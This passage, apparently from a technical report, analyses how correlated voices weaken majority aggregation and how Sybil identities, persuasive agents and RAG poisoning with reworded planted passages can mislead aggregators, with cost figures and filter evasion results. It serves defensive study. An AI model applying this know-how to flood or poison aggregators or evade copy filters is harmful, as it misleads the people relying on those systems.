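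Var(average) = [n × p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)] / n²
= p(1 − p) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)] / n

For m independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)]

This is the effective number of voices. When n is very large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and m approaches 1/ρ.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 voices | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 voices | 9.9 | 2.5 |
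| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from nine opinions to a thousand adds the equivalent of less than half an independent opinion. Even at 0.1, a thousand opinions are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

The formula suits numerical estimates best. Bara shows that it is exact when the errors follow a bell curve and all have the same variance and correlation. Dividing its result by n also gives a weight, the fraction of a vote that each voice should carry.

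The variance also explains a result that Krishna Ladha published in 1992. According to Kaniovski (2008), *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Ladha found that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation is below a limit, which becomes stricter as the panel grows. If the average correlation falls towards zero as voters join, so does the variance of the share who are right. That share settles at 70%, and the majority is almost certain to be right.

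Ladha was concerned with societies that lack free speech, where a few schools of thought dominate. Suppose 1,000 voters belong to ten schools of 100, and the members of a school always vote alike. The average correlation is 0.099, and the effective number is exactly ten. Adding members to these schools leaves that number at ten, while each new school of the same size raises it by one.

### Equal correlations, different majorities

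The derivation assumes that every pair of voters is equally correlated. If the pairs differ, the average correlation still gives the correct variance for a simple average of the votes, but it conceals which voters depend on which. Even when all the pairs are equal, the majority's accuracy depends on more than the correlation. In each of these panels, nine voters are individually right 70% of the time and the effective number of voices is about 2.1:

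| Source of the dependence | Average correlation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All repeat a common signal on 40% of questions | 0.40 | 82% |
| Each separately copies a leader 63% of the time | 0.40 | 72% |
| Six are copies of one voter, three are independent | 0.42 | 70% |

Three independent voters would be right 78% of the time. The common-signal panel does better than that, while the panel that follows a leader barely improves on one voter. The gap between the two panels widens as they grow. Very large common-signal panels are right 88% of the time, compared with 70% for very large panels that follow a leader 63% of the time.

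Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem explains the difference. When voters are independent once the problem is fixed, ρ depends on how much their accuracy varies from problem to problem. How often the majority of a large group is right depends instead on the share of problems on which the voters' accuracy is above one half, which ρ does not measure.

In the panel with six copies, the effective number also understates what a better rule could achieve. The copies always win a simple majority vote, so the panel is only as accurate as one voter. Someone who knew which six were copies could count them as one vote. That would leave four independent votes, and the majority would be right 78% of the time if a coin toss settled ties.

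Researchers who combine machine classifiers have met the same problem. Bara reports that Kuncheva, Whitaker, Shipp and Duin found in 2003 that groups of classifiers with the same individual accuracy could differ substantially in the accuracy of their majority votes. Measures of how much each pair of classifiers differed were not enough to determine how accurate the group's vote would be.

Kaniovski calculates how wide the range can be. Three voters are each right 75% of the time, and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Depending on how the errors fall, their majority can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. These are the two extremes, out of 100 questions:

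| Number of voters who are right | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 55 | 45 |
| Two | 15 | 45 |
| One | 30 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| **Majority right** | **70** | **90** |

The three voters make 75 errors between them in both cases, and the majority is wrong whenever at least two of them err on the same question. In the worst case, 60 of the errors fall in pairs, which makes the majority wrong on 30 questions and less accurate than one voter alone. In the best case, 45 errors fall singly and are outvoted, while the other 30 fall in threes, which makes the majority wrong on only ten questions. The best case beats three independent voters, whose majority would be right 84% of the time, even though its voters are positively correlated.

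Kaniovski also proves two theorems about voters who are equally accurate and equally correlated. In the first, votes depend on each other only in pairs, with no additional dependence among three or more voters. Positive correlation then lowers the accuracy of a competent majority, and negative correlation raises it. In the second, errors follow a different pattern, and correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Which pattern a panel follows cannot be determined from data on pairs of voters.

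Voters who make their mistakes on different questions can reach a more accurate majority than equally accurate voters whose mistakes are independent. Suppose three voters answer 100 questions and each gets 30 wrong. The first voter's errors are all on questions 1 to 30, the second's on 31 to 60 and the third's on 61 to 90. At least two voters are right on every question, so the majority is never wrong. With three independent voters of the same accuracy, the majority would be right only 78% of the time. The correlation between each pair of voters is −0.43, and the effective number of voices is 21, seven times the number of voters.

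Such strong negative correlations are possible only in small panels. A variance cannot be negative, so 1 + ρ(n − 1) cannot be either, and the average correlation cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). This limit is −0.5 for three voters and −0.125 for nine. But a larger panel does not need a strong negative correlation for its majority to be right every time. If nine voters at 70% accuracy spread their errors so evenly that two or three of them are wrong on each question, the majority is always right, although the average correlation is only −0.11.

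## Limiting how many voices one party can enter

The majority models assume a fixed panel, but in an open system anyone who can create accounts can change the panel. Six scripted accounts can outvote three independent ones, and 1,001 can outvote 1,000. An aggregator that cannot tell which voices are copies can still try to limit how many one party enters. How well that works depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity and who checks identities.

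### Why identities are hard to tell apart

The standard analysis is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which distinguishes an entity, the party that acts, from an identity, the name under which others see it. A computer might send the same task to three identities to guard against a dishonest one, but all three may belong to the same party.

If no trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different party, a computer can test identities itself or accept those vouched for by identities it already trusts. Douceur shows that both methods fail in a large network.

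Two parties can prove they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone. The tester might send each identity a puzzle that takes a minute to solve and demand every answer within a minute. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so a party with 100 times that participant's computing power can pass as 100 identities. The tester must also test everyone at once. If it tests identities one after another, a single weak computer can solve each puzzle in turn and collect as many identities as it likes. A storage test partly avoids this problem, because the tester can give each identity a large file of random data and keep asking for excerpts, so that nobody can reuse the space. However, the test ties up most of every honest participant's storage for as long as it runs.

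Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the computer accepts any newcomer for whom 50 accepted identities vouch. A party that obtains 50 accepted identities can then vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources gains if the honest testers work at different times. With 1,000 testers, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 20 groups of 50, one group at a time, and get 20 identities accepted. A system that could tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile party in 60.

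Douceur concludes that resource tests work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and more parties vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic at scale, so the remaining option is a central authority. Some systems depend on one without acknowledging it. A system that identifies computers by network address relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a phone check relies on the phone companies. Such a system can lose its protection when the authority changes its rules for unrelated reasons.

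### What cheap agents change

Douceur's argument does not depend on AI, but AI has made it easier to make many identities behave like different people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that deceptive campaigns used to depend on human labour, which limited their size and quality. A language model can now write a different argument for each account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations.

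Moltbook had about 88 registered agents for every owner. Wiz's researchers got that figure from Moltbook's database rather than from the agents' behaviour. They found a key to the whole database in the code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor's browser. They then compared the number of agents in one table with the number of owners in another, which held the owners' email addresses and X account names.

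An "owner" in this count is therefore a registered account that nobody had matched to a verified person, so someone who signed up with two email addresses would count as two owners. The figure is also an average, so it does not show whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had many thousands. Even a correct list of owners would not have shown who was posting, because the database also exposed the keys that controlled the agents. Until Moltbook closed the gaps on 31 January and 1 February 2026, anyone who found them could have taken over any agent on the site.

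*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites Moltbook as some evidence of identity fabrication. The figures are also consistent with people openly running several agents each.

### Voting when extra identities are free

If an aggregator cannot stop people from creating extra identities, it could try to choose a voting rule that gives them no reason to. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes under other names. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because one extra vote can break a tie.

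*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the voting rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody ever does better by voting more than once or by not voting. With two options, the most responsive such rule chooses an option if every vote favours it and otherwise tosses a coin. The only other rules that meet these conditions toss the coin more often.

No rule can do better. Suppose option A has 100 votes and option B has one. Going from one A vote to two must not make A more likely to win, or a lone supporter of A would cast a second vote under a false name. It must not make A less likely to win either, or an honest second supporter would stay at home. So A's chance is the same with two votes as with one, and by the same reasoning with 100. A rule that treats the options alike must give each a chance of one half when each has one vote. *Optimal False-Name-Proof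 Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) also notes that a 100-to-1 vote is therefore decided by a coin toss.

In practice this rule discards nearly all the evidence. If nine independent voices are each right 70% of the time, they all agree on only 4% of questions, and the rule is right on 52% overall, which is worse than asking just one of them. A single hostile account can also reduce any unanimous panel to a coin toss by dissenting.

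Wagman and Conitzer then suppose that each extra vote costs something. They write the cost as c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The best rule still accepts a unanimous vote. If both options have votes, the option that leads by d votes wins with probability

1/2 + c × d

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote raises the chance of winning by at most c and costs c, so a false name never pays. With c = 0.15, a lead of four votes is enough for certain victory. As the number of voters grows, leads that small become rare, and the rule almost always picks the option that an honest majority would have picked.

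The guarantee covers only voters who act alone. If two supporters of A each cast an extra vote in a two-to-two tie, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each pays 0.15 and gains 0.30. A rule that also deters groups from sharing the cost has to respond much more weakly to each vote, because each member of a large group pays little per vote. The table shows the probability that each rule assigns to the leading option with nine votes and c = 0.15. The last row shows how often each rule would be right if the nine voters were independent, honest and 70% accurate.

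| Split | Extra votes free | Extra votes cost 0.15 | Same cost, shared within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8–1 | 50% | 100% | 89% |
| 7–2 | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| 6–3 | 50% | 95% | 62% |
| 5–4 | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| **Right overall** | **52%** | **85%** | **67%** |

A simple majority would be right 90% of the time if nobody cheated. Protecting against lone cheats lowers accuracy by five percentage points, and protecting against groups makes nine voices less accurate than one. Adding voters does not solve the group problem. Wagman and Conitzer show that in very large electorates, the group-proof rule contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time if c is 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of voters favour A.

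These voters want their favourite to win whether or not it is correct, as does a party trying to push an aggregator towards a chosen answer. However, c depends on the stakes. If an extra account costs 10 cents and the answer is worth $1,000 to someone, c is 0.0001, and the rule leaves the result partly to chance unless one answer leads by at least 5,000 votes.

### A fee or a scarce resource for each voice

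If each identity carries a fee, a party can enter only as many as its budget covers. Phone verification partly works this way, because each account needs a number that can receive a code. University of Cambridge researchers tracked what dealers charged for these codes over the year to July 2025. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face identity checks. At these prices, outvoting 1,000 honest accounts would cost about $100 with British numbers and $4,900 with Japanese ones. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased codes, one large dealer's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

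The price of one identity can also overstate the price of many. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, study resources that several identities can share. Their example uses prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A code for one account cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and they assume it could verify five accounts, because numbers that supported five or more accounts were common among abusive ones. Each account also needed about half a cent's worth of email registration and puzzle-solving. The cost of 60 accounts was then:

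| How the attacker verifies 60 accounts | Cost |
|---|---|
| One code for each account | $8.74 |
| 12 SIM cards at $0.42 | $5.38 |
| 12 SIM cards at $0.14 | $2.02 |

A defender who multiplied the price of one code by 60 would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Raising the price of a code makes the error worse, because honest people who need one account pay more while the attacker, who uses SIM cards, pays the same. Capping the number of accounts that can share a phone number works better. If each number can verify at most three accounts, a $0.42 card costs $0.14 per account, the same as a code, so using SIM cards no longer saves the attacker money. Honest users with one account pay nothing extra, although someone with a legitimate need for several accounts may have to buy another number. At the lower SIM price, the cap has to be one account per number.

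These prices are old and the capacity of five is an assumption, so the example shows how the calculation works rather than what an attack costs today. A cap on one site also doesn't stop the same SIM card from being used on other sites. According to the University of Cambridge, dealers use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, so only a small part of the card's cost goes toward the fake accounts on each platform.

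A party can reuse a resource over time as well as share it between accounts. If an aggregator holds a deposit but does not spend it, that deposit can support the same identities in every later vote. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a party can divide, transfer and reuse a resource, the cost of maintaining its influence grows more slowly than the number of identities multiplied by the length of time. Money and computer hardware both have these properties. An aggregator that wants the thousandth vote to cost as much as the first must charge something that people cannot reuse.

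One possible limit is to require live human effort for each identity. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) describes a scheme in which every identity must regularly solve a fresh task within a time limit. If a person can solve four tasks in that time, keeping 1,000 identities active takes at least 250 people. This minimum holds only if automated solvers nearly always fail, because a task that a model can solve no longer requires human effort. In 2024, Adler and colleagues already considered CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, inadequate against sophisticated AI.

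### One vote per verified person or organisation

An aggregator can count the owners of identities instead of putting a price on each identity. Reid and colleagues describe a system that ties each agent to a verified *principal*, the party it acts for. If 500 agents endorse a product and all trace back to one principal, the aggregator counts them as one endorsement, so the principal gains no votes by running more agents.

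*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes requiring the legal entity behind an agent to pass an identity check, like those that banks carry out, before anyone can register the agent. Cryptography lets others confirm that the check took place without seeing the documents. A public record links the agent to its owner, so an impostor cannot simply reuse its name.

Allowing one vote per verified principal may still give one party several votes. One person can own ten companies or act through ten people who lend their names. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among the threats to agent identity systems a swarm of distinct, valid identities directed by one adversary. Checking each credential more carefully would not expose the swarm, because the credentials are all valid, so the aggregator would need to know who controls the principals behind them.

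The other weakness is that identity systems may not cover every agent. A company that runs all its own agents can give each one an identity and knows that it controls them all, but no authority can require every agent on the open internet to have one, as Reid and colleagues point out. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but an agent that someone runs on a private computer has no obvious issuer. If an aggregator refuses unverified voices, it may lose many honest ones. If it admits them, it can no longer limit how many voices one party enters.

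*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists identity that resists Sybil attacks as an open problem for AI agents and finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. It suggests that uniqueness might rest on a model's fingerprint, a statement from the operator or a deposit. A fingerprint would count two strangers who use the same model as one voter, and one person who controls six different models as six. A deposit would count money and have the reuse problem described above. Only the operator's statement concerns who controls the agents, and someone trustworthy would need to check it.

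### Personhood credentials

Checking everyone's legal identity creates a record of who said what. A personhood credential, as Adler and colleagues define it, lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives them at most one credential, which they store on a phone or computer. When they sign up to a site, they prove cryptographically that they hold a valid credential and get a pseudonym specific to that site. Signing up again with the same credential produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse a second account. Even if two sites and the issuer compared their records, they could not link the person's pseudonyms.

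The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person at an office or break modern cryptography. It does not need to distinguish human writing from a machine's. It does not need biometrics either, although World ID, which is already in use, uses them to give each human one credential.

An aggregator can rely only on a limit of one account per credential on each site. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single institution controls access and people can choose whom to trust. But the rule of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so if a site accepts five issuers, someone eligible for all five credentials may be able to open five accounts. An aggregator that collects opinions from several sites has a similar problem because of the design's privacy protections. One person who posts on four of the sites appears under four pseudonyms,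 and the design prevents the aggregator from linking them.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. Maleki and colleagues note in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* that the guarantees of World ID and similar systems hold only as far as holders cannot resell or share them. If people will rent out their credentials for $5, each extra voice costs $5. That may still be a much better barrier than a ten-cent phone code, and a site can strengthen it by limiting what each credential may do in a day. Without that limit, one person could connect a thousand agents to a single account and submit a thousand opinions.

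A credential doesn't show where an opinion came from, because its holder may have thought about the question for an hour or pasted in a chatbot's answer.

### Trust graphs

In a trust graph, participants are points and the links between them represent trust. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them together, but honest participants decide whether to link to them. SybilGuard and SybilLimit, two early defences that use trust graphs, assume that few links will join the honest part of the network to the false part. They use that bottleneck to limit how many false identities honest participants accept.

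Other systems limit a cluster's total influence. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge. The protocol uses EigenTrust, an algorithm that redistributes trust in repeated rounds. In each round, every agent divides its trust among the agents it rates well, and then a share ε of all trust returns to a few *seed* agents that an administrator has approved.

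Suppose a cluster of false identities contains no seeds and passes all its trust around internally. Let F be the amount of trust that outsiders send into the cluster each round, as a share of all the trust in the system. Once the totals settle, the cluster's share T satisfies

T = (1 − ε) × (F + T)

which gives

T = F × (1 − ε)/ε

If ε is 0.2 and outsiders send in 1% of all trust, the cluster ends up with 4%. The formula doesn't include the number of identities, so ten false agents get the same 4% in total as ten thousand would. Only more trust from outsiders can raise that share.

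Two details of Johnson's protocol weaken this bound. An agent that has not yet given anyone a good rating counts as trusting every agent equally. If such an agent holds any trust, an attacker can capture more of it by adding identities, which raises F. The protocol also gives every agent a minimum voting weight so that newcomers have some influence, so a party with m new identities gets m times the minimum. If the minimum is 0.01 and a fully trusted agent has a weight of 1, then 10,000 new identities equal 100 trusted agents. Johnson acknowledges that the minimum offers little protection when agents cost almost nothing to create, and recommends limits on the rate of registration, costs for operators and checks for suspicious behaviour. Removing the minimum would fix this second weakness but leave honest newcomers with no influence until someone vouched for them.

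Johnson tested parts of the protocol in simulations with 100 agents, some of them malicious. It accepted fewer bad contributions than majority voting, but the number of agents was fixed, so the simulations did not show what happens when an attacker keeps adding identities.

The bound also assumes that outsiders give their trust carefully. An attacker who persuades well-connected agents to trust a false one raises F directly, and AI agents may be easy to persuade. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which adding one persuasive adversary to a debate between agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An attacker who takes over an existing agent avoids the bottleneck, because the agent keeps the trust it has earned. On Moltbook, the exposed keys would have allowed this for every agent on the site. The bound also affects honest people, since a small community with few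 links to anyone else looks much like a false cluster and receives equally little influence.

### A thousand people and one model

Even if all of these defences worked, the aggregator could still receive answers that all came from one source. A thousand honest people who have never met could each pay the fee, prove that they are distinct, earn the trust of others and submit one answer copied from the same chatbot.

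Stricter identity checks would not help in this case, because nobody has cheated. Such checks establish who submitted each answer, but the answers are dependent because of the models that produced them. Johnson's protocol does not require reviewers to run on different models. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, someone who deploys an agent cannot see which models the other agents share.

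## Looking for a shared source in the wording of answers

Answers copied from one chatbot may read alike even when identity checks find nothing wrong. An aggregator often has only the text, so comparing texts is an obvious way to look for copies. The comparison can wrongly flag independent answers, because people who have never met can write the same sentence. It can also miss a shared source, because a language model can reword one document in many ways.

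### Why text alone cannot settle the question

Bara proves that no rule that reads only the reports can always tell a copy from independent support. Take again two matching reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time, with neither answer favoured beforehand. Their shared answer has a probability of 0.70 if the second report copies the first. If they are independent, the probability is

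0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

The aggregator sees the same two reports either way, so it must respond in the same way. The correct responses are 0.145 apart, and any single number misses at least one of them by half that distance, or about 0.072. The best compromise, 0.772, misses both by that much. For sources that are right with probability p, the smallest possible worst-case error is

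p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2 × [p² + (1 − p)²])

Nine identical yes reports justify a probability of 0.70 if eight are copies of the ninth, and 0.9995 if all nine are independent. Any single probability given in response must be wrong by at least about 0.15 in one of those cases. Picking the number at random does not help, because the average error in at least one case is still that large. The problem grows with the number of reports. With only two, the error can be kept to 0.075 or less in both cases.

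An aggregator can still be right on average. If half of the agreeing pairs it receives are copies, the shared answer is right about 77% of the time across all the pairs, which matches the compromise. But the probability should drop to 71% for a pair whose wording makes copying 95% likely, and rise to 83% for one whose wording makes copying only 10% likely. Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of this kind, but experiments are needed to determine how strong it is.

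For very short answers, wording is almost no evidence of a shared source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what happens when an aggregator deletes repeated sentences. In its model, two sources issue three reports each, and each report is right 65% of the time. If every report of an answer uses the same sentence, such as "The state is 1", at most one report survives for each answer. Six independent reports that agree should raise the probability of their answer from 0.5 to 0.976, but after the deletions the aggregator reaches only 0.65. If every sentence is different, the aggregator deletes nothing. It then reaches 0.976 even when each source's three reports are certain to match, in which case the correct probability is 0.775.

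### An experiment that separates wording from evidence

Longer texts give a filter more wording to compare. Bara tested one such filter by varying the evidence behind a set of reports separately from their wording. A small language model again estimated the revenue of invented companies from short memos, this time for 200 companies with four reports each. The four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. A program then replaced the explanation attached to each estimate with a stock explanation, without changing the estimate. The four explanations were worded similarly in half of the conditions and differently in the other half. Bara had first tried asking the model for different styles, but in a pilot this also changed the accuracy of its estimates.

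The filter converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. It grouped reports whose similarity to each other was above a chosen threshold and counted each group as one source.

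| Change | Correct effect on the number of clusters | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| From similar to different wording | 0 | +1.425 |
| From one memo to four | +3 | +0.040 |

The filter responded strongly to the wording and hardly at all to the evidence. The 95% interval for the effect of evidence runs from −0.045 to 0.120, so the effect may be zero.

These mistakes made the aggregator overconfident. When all four reports came from one memo, the filter found more sources if the reports were worded differently than if they were worded similarly. The aggregator's 95% intervals then contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often, although the estimates were exactly the same. An aggregator that had information about which memo each report came from gave the same results with either wording.

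A better threshold would not have solved the problem. Bara chose a threshold using 60 other companies. With it, the filter merged 62% of the pairs that had separate memos but similar wording and split 85% of the pairs that had the same memo but different wording. Bara then tried every threshold that could change a decision, and the worse of the two error rates never fell below 84.6%. Assigning each report to one of two clusters by coin toss would make both rates about 50%.

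The design explains much of this failure. The program that supplied the explanations never read the reports, so the explanations contained nothing about any particular memo, and comparing them could not have revealed which memo lay behind them. Explanations that a model writes for itself might mention a figure or a company segment that reveals the source. Bara describes the experiment as a deliberately artificial stress test of one filter, on one kind of task, with one small model. The experiment does not show that every text-based defence must fail, or how often wording and evidence conflict in practice.

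### Filters for coordinated passages

Similarity worked much better in a test of planted documents. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) studied systems that look up passages before answering a question. The test used sets of six passages, all supporting the same wrong answer. In some sets the passages were nearly identical, and in others they made the same claim in different words.

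One filter measured word overlap, which is the number of words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Another used embeddings. The table gives results for 500 questions, with false alarms measured on pairs of genuine passages about the same topic.

| Filter | Near-identical sets caught | Reworded sets caught | Genuine pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | Not given |
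| Embedding similarity of 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The embedding filter at 0.95 may be a worse compromise than it looks, because its two rates count different things. It caught 85.8% of *sets*, but its 1.8% false-alarm rate is for *pairs*, and six passages make 15 pairs. If one similar pair is enough to flag a set, and false alarms on different pairs are independent, six genuine passages would set off the filter about 24% of the time, or about 86% at a threshold of 0.90. The true rates may be lower, since pairs that share a passage are probably not independent, but an aggregator should measure them on whole sets before relying on such a filter.

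The reworded sets were also more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave one model, Qwen2.5-72B, each set of six passages along with two passages that supported the right answer and two others. The model repeated the planted answer 4.0% of the time when the six passages were nearly identical and 22.8% when they were reworded. A word-overlap filter would therefore have removed the less persuasive sets and kept the more persuasive ones.

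### How alike independent answers already are

The two studies disagree about embeddings largely because they compare copies with different things. Lee and Kim compare passages that argue for one answer with genuine passages that only share a topic. Genuine passages on a topic can make quite different points, so a close match in meaning is a reasonable sign of coordination. Bara's explanations all described the same calculation, and those based on separate memos could be just as similar as those based on one memo. An aggregator weighing agreement is usually closer to Bara's situation, because independent opinions that are right will also give the same answer.

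News reports fall between these cases. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared a language model's rewrites of articles with independent reports of the same event. Across several embedding models, the typical similarity to the original article was between 0.89 and 0.98 for the rewrites and between 0.84 and 0.94 for the independent reports. A threshold of 0.90 could therefore treat two reporters who had each gone to the scene as one source.

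Testing a threshold only on unrelated texts would hide this problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. That threshold looks extreme when compared with answers to different requests, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11.

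Some convergence remained after this correction. Pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had no comparable set of human answers, so they could not tell how much of the remaining convergence is specific to models. The useful baseline for an aggregator is answers to the same question, or at least the same kind of question, from sources known to be separate.

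### Phrases, names and figures

Word overlap is still good at finding text that people have reprinted with few changes. Metales and colleagues applied it to 200,000 English news articles, comparing runs of five words, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 shared a source, most often a news agency or a common owner. The other 27 matched only because of standard text such as login notices. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, but it also removed seven correct links.

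The filter also found 92% of reprints after the researchers had removed the agency's credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. It found none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten.

Rewriting changes the phrasing but tends to keep names, dates and amounts. Independent reporters usually add details of their own, such as another witness or a different figure. Metales and colleagues therefore flagged a later article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, figures and quotations were missing from an earlier one. This test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model had produced them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When a model added invented details to its rewrites, the test still caught 74%.

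The test did poorly on ordinary journalism. Of 63 pairs of articles that shared a source, such as an agency story or press release, it flagged only 11, or 17%. Reporters who work from a press release often add facts of their own, so their articles look independent by this measure even though the central claim comes from one source.

Phrase matching worked better. Given one of those 63 pairs and one independent pair, it scored the same-source pair higher 90% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% for the tests based on names. Every pair shared too little text for the usual filter to link them, so a few long phrases in common can point to a shared source even when the articles as a whole look different.

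None of these measures captures what an article claims. "The minister confirmed the payment" and "the minister denied the payment" mention the same minister, but a filter that merges them would discard a disagreement. An aggregator should therefore compare the answers as well as the texts before treating one as a repeat of the other.

### Recognising the model behind a text

Wording can also reveal which model wrote a text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to tell seven models apart by their writing about financial risk. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

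| Treatment of the text | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 53.1% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

The classifier's errors could also look like confident answers. A version that could decline to answer when unsure still named a single wrong model for 41% of the restyled texts.

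*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more durable traces. Its classifiers told models apart about as well after paraphrasing or translation as before, although summarising reduced their accuracy by more than 38%. Differences in training may explain part of the contrast. The classifier in Armstrong's table was trained only on original texts, and another, trained on the same kinds of rewriting, reached at least 99.3% accuracy. An aggregator that does not know how the answers were altered should expect results closer to those in the table.

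Similar wording does not show that two answers came from the same model, and nearly identical answers may come from different companies' models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models each answered a request 50 times, and the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. Answers from the same model may also rest on different evidence. Recognising a model still gives the aggregator a reason to look up how often that model's copies err together, or to examine patterns over many questions.

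### How far a match should move the aggregator

The results on names and figures change the odds that two texts share a source in the same way as other evidence. If the test flags a pair, the odds are multiplied by the fraction of same-source pairs that it flags, divided by the fraction of independent pairs that it flags. If the test doesn't flag the pair, the multiplier is the fraction of same-source pairs that it leaves unflagged, divided by the same fraction for independent pairs.

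| Kind of shared source | Pairs flagged | Odds multiplied by, if flagged | Odds multiplied by, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by the model phi4 | 91% | 91 | 0.09 |
| The same, with invented details | 74% | 74 | 0.26 |
| Journalists using one source | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

The multipliers for a flag are rough because they are based on a single false alarm in 100 independent pairs. If the actual false alarm rate were 5%, which is consistent with the data, the multipliers would be a fifth as large.

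If two articles agree, each is right 70% of the time, and there is a one-half chance that one repeats the other's source, the probability that their shared answer is right is 0.772. When journalists wrote both articles, that probability falls to 0.71 if the test flags them and rises only to 0.78 if it doesn't. A match in wording can therefore justify a large discount, but the lack of a match is poor evidence of independence unless the test is known to catch the kind of copying at hand. It is even weaker evidence when someone stands to gain from the answer, because anyone who wants their copies to count separately has a reason to reword them.

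Removing detected copies can be worthwhile. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles and asked phi4, a small language model, which claims to accept. When ten rewrites of an article repeated each false claim, phi4 accepted 67% of those claims. When phi4 saw only one report from each detected group of copies, it accepted 14% of the false claims, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. When two outlets agreed on a false claim without copying each other's text, filtering out copies only reduced acceptance from 62% to 61%. Detecting such coordination requires information from outside the articles, such as who owns the outlets and when each one published.

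## Looking for a shared source in records and past answers

A provenance record can supply some of this outside information because it describes how a voice came about, which the wording of an answer cannot reliably show. When there is no record, or no reason to believe it, an aggregator can compare the voices' answers to many earlier questions. It can also send its own test questions to identify the model that produces a voice.

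### What a provenance record should hold

A useful record has four entries: the model and its version, the party that controls the agent, the documents the agent read, and the outputs it read from other agents. The last entry is easy to overlook, but without it an aggregator can't follow evidence through a chain of agents. Suppose four agents report on whether a firm will default:

| Agent | Documents read | Other agents' outputs read | Evidence roots |
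|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audited accounts | None | Audited accounts |
| B | None | A's report | Audited accounts |
| C | Bank payment data | B's report | Audited accounts, bank payment data |
| D | Audited accounts | None | Audited accounts |

If the record listed only documents, B would appear to share no sources with A, even though everything B has read about the firm comes from A's report.

Bara distinguishes a record that lists each report's roots from a fuller one that shows how the reports derive from one another. The reports from A, B and D have identical lists of roots. The fuller record shows that D read the accounts directly, so D may have noticed something A missed. B saw only A's report, so it can add nothing unless its model contributed its own knowledge.

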